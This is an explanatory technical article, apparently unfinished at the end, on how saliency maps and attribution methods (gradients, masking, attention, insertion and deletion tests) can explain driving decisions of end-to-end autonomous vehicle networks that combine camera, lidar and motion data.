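# Explaining autonomous vehicle decisions that combine video, sensor and time-series inputs

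## What goes into a driving decision, and what a saliency map says about it

The software in a self-driving car controls steering, acceleration and braking using data from several sensors at once. Cameras supply video, a laser range sensor (lidar) measures distances, and the car's own instruments record its speed and steering over time. In many recent systems, a neural network does most of the processing that turns these inputs into the car's next movement. Engineers train the network on recorded or simulated driving instead of writing its rules, and they cannot simply read those rules off its millions of internal numbers afterwards.

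Saliency maps try to explain part of a driving decision. A saliency map scores each part of the input, such as a pixel, a laser point or a moment of the speed record, by how much one particular output depended on it. Assigning such scores is called attribution. Researchers developed most attribution methods for image classifiers, which take one photograph and return one label. A driving network takes several kinds of input and returns a path, and both differences cause problems for these methods.

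### The three streams

In an invented example, a car is driving down a residential street at dusk at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The front and front-right cameras capture her, and the lidar returns a few dozen points from her coat and legs. The speed log shows that the car was already slowing gently as it approached the van. The planner, the model that outputs the car's next movements, now brakes hard.

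The braking looks right, but the planner may be relying on the pedestrian's shape in either image, the lidar points, the van, or the speed log, since a car that is slowing down tends to keep slowing down. Any of these would produce the same braking on this street. But if the pedestrian stepped out in front of a car moving at constant speed, a planner that relied on the speed log would hit her.

The three streams differ in almost every respect. Typical figures come from nuScenes, a public dataset that Caesar and colleagues released in 2019, with recordings from Boston and Singapore:

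| Stream | One reading | Rate | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 1600 × 900 pixels in three colours, from each of six cameras | 12 images a second | brightness, 0 to 255 |
| Lidar | one sweep of roughly 35,000 points, each with three coordinates and a reflection strength | 20 sweeps a second | metres |
| Motion data | a handful of numbers: speed, acceleration, turning rate, steering angle | about 100 readings a second for steering and acceleration | metres per second, metres per second squared, radians |

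One round of images from the six cameras contains about 26 million numbers, one lidar sweep about 140,000, and one reading of the motion data perhaps a dozen. A production car that uses half a minute of past motion data takes in far more. These counts don't show how much each input influences a decision. The current speed, a single number, can matter more to the next half-second of driving than most of the pixels combined.

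Cars carry several types of sensor because each fails in different conditions. Yeong, Panduru and Walsh (2025) review the trade-offs in *Exploring the Unseen*. Cameras capture colour, texture and fine detail but work less well in low light, glare and bad weather. Lidar measures depth precisely but also suffers in bad weather. The review separates both from the sensors that measure the vehicle's own state, such as its position, speed and acceleration. A designer would hope that lidar makes up for what the cameras lose at dusk, but whether a trained planner uses it that way has to be measured.

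To use the streams together, a network has to convert them to a common form. In one widely used design, image layers turn each camera picture into a coarse grid of feature vectors (lists of numbers that summarise a patch), while separate layers sort the lidar points into cells and compute a vector for each cell. The network then projects both onto a bird's-eye view, a top-down grid around the car, so that the pedestrian's camera and lidar features land in roughly the same cell, where the network adds or concatenates them. The motion data usually go through a small network that turns them into one vector, which enters the main network near the end, where the planner computes its output.

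After the join, the vector in the pedestrian's cell mixes camera and lidar data, so a high score for the cell doesn't distinguish the camera's contribution from the lidar's. To separate them, an attribution method has to trace the score back through the join to the raw inputs, or change the raw inputs and observe the output. The short path of the motion data also makes it easy for the model to learn to rely on them.

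### Modules or one network

The need for saliency maps depends on the system's design. A modular system splits the driving task into parts with readable outputs. A detector puts a box around a pedestrian, a tracker estimates her walking speed, a prediction module places her in the lane one second from now, and the planner brakes because her predicted path crosses the car's. If the car failed to brake, an engineer could check whether the box was missing. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the software of Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, as around thirty modules in six layers, and lists the ability to trace an error to its source as a major advantage of modular designs.

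An end-to-end system replaces the chain of modules with one learned model from sensors to driving. Tampuu and colleagues use the term for any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, whatever its inputs and outputs and however many stages its training has. Its advantage is that no information is lost between modules. A box around an object discards everything the box doesn't describe, whereas an end-to-end network could in principle infer a hidden car at night from the reflection of its headlights. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) use information theory to make the same point in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, arguing that an intermediate decision can only lose information. The drawback is that few intermediate outputs remain to inspect.

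A modular design makes a driving system's decisions only partly explainable. Xu and colleagues say modular systems are better suited to forensic analysis, but that developers do not design current ones for it. Each module becomes a computer-vision problem with its own leaderboard, and people lose sight of the driving task. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, argue that explaining single modules does not make the whole system transparent. The detector in a modular system is usually a neural network too, so its output also needs explaining. Many recent planners fall between modular and end-to-end designs, using one jointly trained network that also produces intermediate outputs such as detected objects and lane lines. An engineer can read those outputs, but they do not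 prove that the planner used them.

Japan submitted a paper to a UN working group in October 2026 that raises three concerns about end-to-end driving, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that catalogues vehicle-regulation documents. The concerns are limited visibility into how the system reaches decisions, poor reproducibility, and difficulty finding root causes after an accident. Japan proposes that the group first identify the issues and only then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

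### A single number to explain

Every saliency method scores parts of the input by their relevance to a single number. An image classifier already outputs suitable numbers, such as its score for the label "dog". A planner instead outputs a trajectory, which is a list of future positions. Models trained on nuScenes commonly output six positions half a second apart, which makes twelve coordinates, and someone has to reduce these to one number before applying a saliency method.

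One choice is the distance from the original trajectory. Run the planner on the full input to get positions $p_1$ to $p_6$, run it again on an altered input to get $p'_1$ to $p'_6$, and average the gaps:

$$D = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6} \lVert p_t - p'_t \rVert$$

Suppose the planner in the dusk scene brakes at 3 metres per second squared, which stops the car after about 10.7 metres. Suppose also that with the cameras and lidar blanked out, the planner has only the motion data and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The car would then travel 19.5 metres in three seconds, and the average gap $D$ would be 3.8 metres.

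Distance covers every kind of change but does not distinguish between them. A mask that makes the car swerve can produce the same 3.8 metres as one that makes it stop braking. Distance also does not work with gradients, because $D$ has its lowest possible value, zero, at the unaltered input, and its slope there is therefore either zero or undefined.

Braking strength, the planned deceleration, avoids both problems because it has a direction and a slope. Here it is 3 with the full input and 1 with the motion data alone. But it covers only braking, so its saliency map leaves out whatever made the planner keep to the left of the van.

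Some planners score a fixed set of candidate paths and pick the one with the highest score. The obvious target for a saliency map is then the score of the chosen path, which behaves much like a classifier's label score. But if the set contains two nearly identical braking paths, a small change in input can shift score from one to the other, and the map then highlights regions that made no practical difference to the car. The gap in score between the best stopping path and the best path that drives on is often a better target, because people ask why the car stopped when it could have continued. Different targets give different maps of the same moment, so a published map that does not name its target is hard to interpret.

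### Gradients, masking and attention

Gradient methods use calculus. A neural network is a long differentiable function, so the same procedure that trains it (backpropagation) can also compute how fast the output $y$ changes when one input value $x_i$ changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced the simplest such map for image classifiers in 2013, the absolute derivative:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

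A gradient saliency map requires one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) and one backward pass, and it covers every pixel, laser point and speed reading at once. It measures how sensitive the decision is to a tiny change in each input, which can differ greatly from how much the decision depends on that input. Suppose the braking is $1 + 2\min(1, e)$, where $e$ is the amount of visual evidence for a pedestrian. Once $e$ passes 1, the braking stays at 3. If the pedestrian is in plain view and $e$ equals 2, a small change in her pixels doesn't affect the braking, so the derivative is zero and the map leaves her blank, even though the braking would fall from 3 to 1 without her.

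Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy in 2017, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their integrated gradients start from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, move in a straight line to the real input $x$, and average the derivative along the way:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the small example the baseline is $e = 0$. The slope is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average is 1. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 2, which is exactly the braking that the pedestrian's presence adds. In general the scores sum to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline. Plain derivatives come in incompatible units (braking per grey level, braking per metre, braking per metre per second), so they can't be used to rank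 a pixel against a speed reading. Integrated gradients are in the units of the output for every stream, which makes that comparison possible. They require more computation than plain derivatives, between 20 and 300 gradient computations by the original paper's estimate.

Masking methods need no calculus and no access to the inside of the model. They hide part of the input, rerun the model and compare. Hiding one patch at a time misses cases where two patches carry the same evidence, so Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many patches at random. Their method draws a coarse grid, typically seven by seven, sets each cell to visible or hidden with equal probability, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount. It repeats this for $N$ masks $M_1$ to $M_N$, runs the model on each masked image, and computes for each pixel $\lambda$:

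$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel, $f$ is the numerical output to be explained, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility of a pixel, here one half. The formula weights each mask by the output it produced. If we ignore the masks' soft edges, $S(\lambda)$ is the average output over the runs in which pixel $\lambda$ was visible.

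On that reading, only differences within the map carry information, because even a pixel that has no effect on braking can score well above zero. To keep the numbers small, suppose the planner uses only the front camera and the motion data, and brakes at about 2.8 in runs that leave the pedestrian visible and at about 1.2 in runs that hide her. Her pixels then score about 2.8. A pixel of empty sky scores about 2.0, because the pedestrian is visible in half of the runs that show that pixel. If the target is the distance $D$, the weighting has to be reversed, since a large $D$ means that the mask hid something important.

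RISE used 4,000 to 8,000 masks for one photograph. Random masks also do not show how to divide credit between two sensors that provide the same evidence. Once the lidar and the second camera are included again, hiding the pedestrian in the front camera alone may not change the decision. Shapley values offer one rule for dividing the credit, by averaging the effect of each part over combinations of the others.

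The third family reads numbers that the model computes anyway. A transformer, the type of network behind most recent planners, represents its input as tokens, each a vector for one image patch, one lidar cell or one time step. To update a token $i$, it compares that token with every token $j$, turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and forms a weighted average:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

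The vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ are learned projections of the two tokens, and $d$ is their length. If the planner's token gives a weight of 0.4 to the patch that contains the pedestrian, that patch contributes 40 per cent of the average in that layer. Drawing these weights over the image gives a map with almost no extra computation.

An attention weight doesn't show what the patch contributed or what later layers did with it. A patch can have a large weight and a vector close to zero. The weights must sum to one even when nothing in the image matters. A transformer also has many layers, each with several sets of weights, and by the later layers the token for the pedestrian's patch also contains information from neighbouring patches. Attention weights are therefore best used to list patches that may have influenced the decision, which takes little compute, and one of the other methods can then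 check that list.

### Testing a map against the model

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. A saliency map that highlights the pedestrian can easily look sensible without being faithful, so its appeal to the viewer is a poor reason to believe it. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets to output both an action and its reasons, from a list of four actions and 21 explanations that crowd workers had assigned to the clips. Training on the reasons improved the predicted actions, but the score for the reasons measures agreement with the crowd workers. A network could learn to output "obstacle: person" whenever a person stands in the road, even if its braking depended on something else.

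Hosseini Azad and colleagues identify a related fault in earlier designs of this kind, where the component that produced the reasons had no information about the action it was meant to justify. They feed the action scores into that component and give credit only when the action and the reason are both correct. This ties the two outputs more closely, but they still judge correctness against human labels.

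Insertion and deletion tests, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed together with RISE, check a saliency map against the model's own output. The deletion test removes parts of the input in order of their scores, highest first, and the output should fall quickly if the map is faithful. The insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the parts in the same order, so the output should rise quickly.

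Cut the front camera image of the dusk scene into four regions: pedestrian, van, road and sky. Map A ranks them in that order. Map B ranks the van first, then the road, the sky and finally the pedestrian. With invented values for the braking (in metres per second squared), the tests might run as follows:

| Regions removed or added | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
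|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The average of each column is a substitute for the area under the curve, which papers usually report. Map A does better on both tests, with the lower average for deletion and the higher one for insertion. The braking never falls below 1.0 because the speed log still records a slowing car, and no map of the camera image can explain that remaining braking.

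All of this depends on the baseline value, which replaces the removed part of the input. Painting grey over a pedestrian leaves a grey slab in the street, which may never have appeared in the planner's training data and which the planner may brake for. The output then changes, or stays the same, because of the slab rather than the pedestrian's absence. Blurring the region or painting in plausible road surface reduces the problem, though the painted road is a guess about what was behind the pedestrian. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion.

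The choice of baseline can cause more trouble for integrated gradients. A pixel equal to its baseline scores exactly zero because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, so with a black baseline the darkest parts of a pedestrian in a black coat at dusk score close to zero. Motion data have a similar problem, because a speed of zero means a stationary car, not an unknown speed. To find out whether the earlier slowing mattered, one would replace the speed log with a constant 8 metres per second, as if the car had been cruising, and check whether the planner still brakes as hard.

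A deletion test tends to give a masking method better scores when both fill the removed parts of the input in the same way. A good deletion score is therefore evidence about a saliency map relative to one baseline, the fill used in the test. The evidence is much stronger if the score stays good with a different baseline.

### Early work on a single camera

Saliency maps for driving began with networks that had one input stream and one output. Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues at NVIDIA (2016) developed *VisualBackProp* to debug a convolutional network that steered a car from a single front camera. Their method averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer. It enlarges the deepest average to the size of the layer before, multiplies it point by point with that layer's average, and repeats down to the input image. The resulting map highlights regions that were active in every layer.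 The method takes less computation than a forward pass and could run while the car drove. In a 2017 follow-up, the NVIDIA group tested the maps by shifting parts of the image sideways. Shifting only the salient pixels changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the maps show what matters to a lane-following network. However, the method never uses the network's output, so it would draw the same map for steering and braking if one network did both.

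In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a steering network with an attention layer that weights regions of the camera image before the network predicts the steering angle. To check which regions affected the prediction, they grouped the highly weighted areas into blobs, masked each blob in turn, and kept only those whose removal changed the prediction, which left a simpler map. Across three datasets with 16 hours of driving in total, the attention layer did not make the steering less accurate. Using attention to select regions before masking also suits larger systems, because it limits the computationally heavy reruns to a few regions. But masking one blob at a time assumes that no other input contains the same evidence, which is often a tolerable assumption with one camera but usually not with two cameras and a lidar.

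### Who wants an explanation, and how soon

Developers want explanations so they can find faults before the car does harm. They can run a computer overnight on a few hundred recorded moments, which leaves time for thousands of forward passes per moment. They gain most from comparing many cases, for example to see whether the planner depends on the speed log whenever it brakes or only in this street.

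A safety driver, who sits in a test car ready to take over, has a fraction of a second to react. If one forward pass takes 50 milliseconds, running 4,000 masks one after another takes 200 seconds, during which the example car would cover 1.6 kilometres. Only attention weights, a single gradient or something like VisualBackProp is fast enough, and attention and plain gradients have the weaker claim to faithfulness. Yeong and colleagues call for real-time explanations that do not compromise safety or accuracy, but this does not resolve the trade-off between speed and faithfulness.

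Crash investigators have weeks, so computing time hardly matters to them, but they need the original inputs and the exact version of the network. A UN forum adopted rules on automated driving in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they require a data storage system. Neither that article nor the list of provisions in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) mentions a duty to explain individual decisions. The version of the rules for type approval is not yet binding, because governments have six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026).

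Investigators can compute a saliency map after a crash only if the recorder kept the network's inputs. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* likens the recorder to an aircraft's black box that logs time-stamped flags, for example when the system braked or signalled. Investigators can use these flags to reconstruct what the car did, but can't feed them back into the network. A proposed amendment to the draft, which GlobalAutoRegs also catalogues, would make images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. For the car at dusk, this would preserve the camera images of the pedestrian, but rerunning the planner would also require the matching lidar sweeps and the speed log.

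## Half a minute of video: Tesla's two-billion-token input

The proposed amendment to the UN draft would save images from the seven seconds before a crash, but a driving network may use a much longer stretch. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, uses a figure of thirty seconds, because some decisions depend on things the cameras no longer show. In his February 2026 talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he gives the example of a stop sign, where the car has to keep track of who got there first. Thirty seconds of video from seven or eight cameras is too much data for most attribution methods to be practical in their simple form. Video is also harder to analyze than a single photograph because each frame mostly repeats the one before it, so hiding one frame removes very little information.

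### How the figure adds up

Elluswamy presented the two-billion figure in October 2025 at a workshop of ICCV, a computer-vision conference. In that talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), he describes a single end-to-end network that takes in raw video together with the route, the car's speed and other motion data. He put the input at about two billion tokens and the output at roughly two, the next steering command and the next acceleration. wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) carries a translation of his post on X from the same week, which sets out the sum. It counts one token for each square of 5 × 5 pixels:

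$$\frac{7 \times 36\ \text{frames/s} \times 5{,}000{,}000\ \text{pixels} \times 30\ \text{s}}{25\ \text{pixels per patch}} \approx 1.5\ \text{billion patches}$$

That is a quarter short of two billion. An eighth camera, which some Tesla models have, brings the total to 1.7 billion. The other inputs in the post add little. In half a minute, motion data at 100 readings a second come to 3,000 samples, and audio at 48,000 readings a second to 1.44 million. The post gives no size for the maps and the route.

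Two billion is best read as a round number for a hypothetical system. In February, Elluswamy said the count depends on how one divides the input into tokens. In a second talk with the same title, in June 2026, he called the figures an illustration, not the exact configuration. He also compared them with the input to language models, which he estimated at a million or a couple of million tokens. He added that language models run in data centres, while Tesla's network has to run on a computer in the car.

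On a recruiting page, Tesla (2025) advertises chips that process a million video pixels in about a millisecond. At that rate, the 37.8 billion pixels in the formula would take about 38 seconds, so the car cannot be processing the full half-minute from scratch every time it steers. It presumably keeps compact results from earlier frames, works at a lower resolution, or both.

The imbalance between the video and motion streams matters as much for attribution as the total input size does. The input contains about 500,000 image patches for every motion sample. A random mask that treats all inputs alike will almost never hide the whole speed log while leaving the video intact, so the motion data need their own masks.

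Elluswamy warns that a network with so many inputs can easily learn accidental correlations instead of the real causes of a good driving decision, which is the kind of error attribution methods exist to detect. His example is a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. Tesla tries to prevent this by selecting training data from a fleet that, he says, drives the equivalent of 500 years every day. More varied data should make such errors rarer, but an engineer would still have to test whether a particular braking decision depended on the branches.

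### Outputs that an engineer can read

Elluswamy writes that the network that predicts steering and acceleration can also predict 3D occupancy (which parts of the space around the car are filled), other road users, traffic lights, signs, road boundaries and answers in plain language. It can also produce Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that an engineer can view from any angle. According to his post, Tesla's version of this method runs in about 220 milliseconds, while conventional methods can take tens of minutes. He also writes that a smaller version of the language-reasoning model already runs in version 14 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software.

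These outputs help engineers find faults. If the car parks too close to a white car, as in the June example, an engineer can check whether the reconstruction puts the white car in the wrong place. If it does, the network probably got the geometry wrong.

A correct reconstruction proves much less. Like any readable intermediate output, it shows what information the network can extract from its input, but the braking may have depended on something else, and an attribution concerns what the braking depended on. In February, Elluswamy said that engineers can attach the reasoning outputs during training and detach them when the car drives. The braking then can't depend directly on those outputs, although training with them will have shaped the features it uses.

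Written reasoning is better evidence for why the network acted if the network produces it first and computes the action from it. The ICCV talk describes this as an option for difficult situations. Because the text is then an input to the action, an engineer can test it like any other input. If the engineer changes "the road ahead is closed" to "the road ahead is open" and the steering stays the same, the sentence had little effect on the decision.

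Tesla also has the gradients needed for attribution in the strict sense. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy's post: "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". He was describing an advantage in training, but the same gradients would produce a saliency map for the steering command.

### What each method would need

The table shows the estimated requirements for three ways of dividing the video, assuming that one forward pass takes 50 milliseconds whatever the input and that each token is a vector of 1,024 two-byte numbers. The first assumption is generous.

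| Division of the video | Parts | Time to mask each part once | Stored values for one layer | One full attention matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 patches, 30 seconds | 1.5 billion | 2.4 years | 3.1 terabytes | 4.6 million terabytes |
| 5 × 5 patches, one moment | 1.4 million | 19 hours | 2.9 gigabytes | 3.9 terabytes |
| 7 × 7 cells per camera, one-second blocks | 10,290 | 9 minutes | 21 megabytes | 212 megabytes |

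Masking suffers through the number of passes. Random masks, as in RISE, test many parts in each pass, which looks like a way out. But small parts have small effects, and it takes many runs to separate a small effect from the noise that the other masked parts create. Suppose that the braking varies across $N$ random masks with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that hiding one particular part lowers the average braking by $\delta$. Half the runs show the part and half hide it, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. For $\delta$ to be three times that error, the number of masks has to be

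$$N = \frac{36\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$ metres per second squared, $N$ is about 2,300 passes, which take two minutes to compute. If an engineer cuts that part into ten shorter ones, each with a tenth of the effect, $N$ rises a hundredfold to 230,000, and the computing time rises to more than three hours.

A gradient map still needs only one forward and one backward pass, but it needs a lot of memory because backpropagation uses the values each layer produced in the forward pass. At 3.1 terabytes a layer, a network of 24 layers would need 74 terabytes, and more in practice because real layers produce several sets of values each. Engineers can save the values from only some layers and recompute the rest, which reduces memory use but adds roughly one forward pass. Integrated gradients repeats the computation 20 to 300 times.

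Attention weights take almost no extra computation in a small model, but their number grows with the square of the number of tokens. The last column of the table counts a single set of weights, and a layer usually has several. Efficient software computes the weights in small blocks and discards them, so an engineer who wants to see them has to compute them again. The weights for the planner's token are manageable, at 1.5 billion numbers or 3 gigabytes. But they cover only the step in which the planner reads the other tokens, and by then those tokens have mixed information from many places and times. Tracing that information back to its sources requires the full matrices of the earlier layers.

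### Grouping and compression

The coarsest division in the table makes masking feasible but loses detail. On a 5-megapixel image, each of the 49 cells measures roughly 370 by 270 pixels, large enough to contain both the pedestrian and the edge of the van. Masking a one-second block can't show whether the network reacted to her first step or to her position in the lane.

An engineer can recover some detail by starting with coarse blocks and subdividing only those that matter. This avoids most of the passes. But when two blocks contain the same evidence, the search drops both unless it uses random masks that sometimes hide them together.

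Grouping leaves the network unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the number of stored values or attention weights. Those numbers fall only if the network itself compresses its input. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an encoder that does this for end-to-end driving, called Flex. It uses a small set of learned vectors, called scene tokens, to collect information from the image tokens of all cameras and time steps together. The rest of the driving model then works with the scene tokens. With 1,000 of them, each set of attention weights after the encoder would hold a million numbers.

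Attributing a decision to scene tokens takes little compute, but the result is hard to interpret. A cell in a bird's-eye view corresponds to a place on the road. Flex deliberately does without such a grid, so a scene token has no fixed place, camera or moment, and an engineer can't interpret a high score for scene token 212 until someone traces it back to the pixels. That requires passing a gradient through the encoder, where the large arrays are. Compression does rule out some explanations, because whatever the encoder discards cannot affect the decision.

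### Hiding a stretch of time

A mask for video has to cover time as well as space, so RISE's grid of cells becomes a grid of blocks, each hiding one area of the image for a number of frames. The length of the blocks makes a large difference, because a network that loses only one frame can get nearly the same information from the frames on either side. At 36 frames a second, neighbouring frames are 28 milliseconds apart, and in that time the car in the dusk scene travels 22 centimetres and a pedestrian at walking pace about 4.

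Suppose the braking depends on the clearest view of the pedestrian during the past second, and several frames show her equally well. Hiding any single frame then has no effect. A map built from single-frame masks would score all 36 frames at zero, even though hiding all of them would remove her influence on the braking.

Bayer, Münch and Arens (2022), in *Deep Saliency Map Generators for Multispectral Video Classification*, adapted three image methods to 32-frame video clips, with each scene recorded in both visible light and thermal infrared. A network has to name which of eight actions, such as waving, the actors perform. For RISE, the researchers varied the number of blocks in time and kept an 8 × 8 grid in space. On visible-light clips with the 3D-ResNet 18 network, the average insertion score was 0.64 with two blocks of 16 frames, 0.56 with four blocks, and 0.43 with eight. Higher scores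 are better, so the longest masks gave the best maps.

Redundant frames would explain that pattern, but so would noise, because using eight blocks in time instead of two means estimating four times as many cells. The evidence is also uneven. On infrared clips, the same network's score fell only from 0.61 to 0.58, and the deletion scores barely changed. Results also varied widely between clips, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.3. Increasing the number of masks from 100 to 10,000 raised the visible-light insertion score only from 0.55 to 0.62.

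Grad-CAM scored higher than RISE on insertion in every comparison, for example 0.71 against 0.54 on infrared clips. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by the gradient of the output at that layer, then sums them into a coarse saliency map. This takes only one forward and one backward pass. An earlier study of still images, *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data* (2021), found that Grad-CAM was the only one of the same three methods fast enough for real-time use. However, Grad-CAM needs a layer whose features are still laid out in space and time, and a planner that works on scene tokens has no such layer after its encoder.

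Bayer and colleagues also report that the maps were more focused when they trained the networks on both spectra, and that Grad-CAM's insertion score on infrared clips rose from 0.71 to 0.83. They scored infrared and visible clips separately, so the result doesn't show how much a network would rely on each of two sensors recording the same scene at once.

### Freezing, blurring and blanking

Choosing a baseline value is also harder with video. Suppose an engineer wants to remove the one second of front-camera video in which the pedestrian steps out from behind the van.

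Freezing the video repeats the last frame before that second, so the pedestrian stays half hidden and nothing moves. If the planner then brakes less, the changes during that second may have mattered, or the planner may be reacting to a contradiction between the motionless video and the speed log, which still shows the car travelling at 8 metres per second.

Blurring the frames removes detail but keeps the movement and rough shapes. If the braking stays the same, the planner did not need the outline of her body or the direction of her gaze.

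Blanking the frames removes the pedestrian, the van and the road together. It also adds two abrupt changes, one when the whole scene vanishes and one when it returns. For a network that compares successive frames, these may be the largest changes in the clip. The three tests can therefore give three different scores for the same second, each correct for what its test measures.

Another option is to nudge the inputs instead of setting them to zero. *What's Behind This Water Table Depth Forecasting?*, by Salis, Sartor and colleagues, does this to explain a network that forecasts groundwater depth at one station in north-west Italy from two years of weekly weather maps. The maps form a video, with rainfall scaled so that zero means the average rather than missing information. The researchers therefore added or subtracted a smooth bump of rainfall at random places and times and weighted each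 bump by how much it changed the forecast. The forecast is a single number, like braking strength, so the method would carry over directly to driving. A bump of half a metre per second in the speed log is much closer to ordinary driving than a log full of zeros.

They used 1,000 runs each for a map over space alone and a map over time alone, and 5,000 for a map over both. In their deletion test, which measures how much error the deletions cause, the combined map scored 0.503, against 0.476 for time and 0.44 for space. Part of its lead comes from its finer ranking, which lets the test delete one place in one week, while the other maps require deleting a whole week or one place in every week. They also point to earlier work that shapes the masks with optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves. Such a mask could keep covering the pedestrian as she crosses the street and walks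 out of the area a fixed block would cover.

### Networks that remember

Some networks pass a summary of the past from one step to the next. Others store features of earlier frames to avoid computing them again. In both cases a frame keeps influencing the output after newer frames arrive, and a mask that starts after the network has processed the frame will not remove that influence.

Suppose the pedestrian has been in view for two seconds, and an engineer hides her only in the last half-second. The stored features still contain her, so the braking falls only from 3.0 to perhaps 2.7 metres per second squared, which could mislead the engineer into thinking the cameras hardly matter. If the engineer hides her from her first appearance and reruns the network from that point, the braking might fall to 1.2. The difference of 1.5 between the two results is what the memory contributed.

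The second test takes much longer. A network that updates ten times a second runs 300 steps in half a minute, so testing a mask that starts at the first step means rerunning all 300, which takes 15 seconds at 50 milliseconds a step. With 4,000 masks, testing a single decision would take almost 17 hours. Clearing the memory is quicker, but it creates another unnatural input, because the car is in the middle of a street with no record of how it got there.

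Recorded motion data also reflect earlier events. If the car had already begun to brake for the pedestrian, removing her from the video leaves the braking in the speed log, so a complete test has to change the log as well.

### Moving a saliency map along with the object

Recomputing a map for every frame wastes effort if little has changed. Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024), in *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compute a full map once and then move it. Their tool, IncX, explains object detectors. For the first frame it uses D-RISE, a version of RISE that weights each random mask by how well the detector still finds the same object in the same place. In later frames a standard tracking algorithm follows the object's box, and IncX shifts and scales the map to match:

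$$p_{t+1}(q) = p_t\big(S^{-1}(T^{-1}(q))\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the map at time $t$, normalised so that its scores sum to one, $q$ is a position in the new frame, and $S$ and $T$ are the scaling and the shift. To score a pixel, IncX undoes the object's movement and growth and looks up the old score at the resulting position. If the box has grown by 10 per cent, the point 33 pixels to the right of the new centre gets the score from 30 pixels to the right of the old centre.

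In each frame, the method also hides all but the highest-scoring pixels and runs the detector to check whether it still finds the object. It starts from the previous frame's threshold and searches until it finds a small set of pixels that passes this check. The map is thus an approximation, but the detector's output confirms that the selected pixels are enough to find the object.

Calderón-Peña and colleagues tested IncX with three detectors on video from four driving datasets and compared it with D-RISE, using 1,000 masks per saliency map for D-RISE. They describe IncX as two orders of magnitude faster in most cases, but their run times don't support that. The largest speedup was 161-fold, from 170.55 seconds to 1.06. In the other eleven combinations of detector and dataset, IncX was between about 6 and 60 times faster, and on nuScenes the speedup was always below 10. If the times are for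 single frames, as 1,000 detector runs would suggest, even 1.06 seconds is too slow for video at ten frames a second.

The quality held up better, with insertion scores within 5 per cent of D-RISE's and correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 between the two methods' maps. The sets of sufficient pixels agreed less, with an overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of 0.33 to 0.71. In one case, with the RT-DETR detector on nuScenes, the deletion score was almost four times worse than D-RISE's.

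IncX assumes that an object is rigid, doesn't rotate and isn't covered by anything. The pedestrian in the dusk scene breaks two of these assumptions, because her legs swing and she appears from behind a van. A more serious problem for explaining a planner is that her importance can change completely while her box stays the same size and moves smoothly, for instance when she leaves the car's path. Moving the map works for a detector because what makes it recognize a person probably stays much the same from frame to frame. But what makes a planner brake can change within a few frames, and a map carried over from half a second ago would still highlight her.

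### Evidence that moves and evidence that stands still

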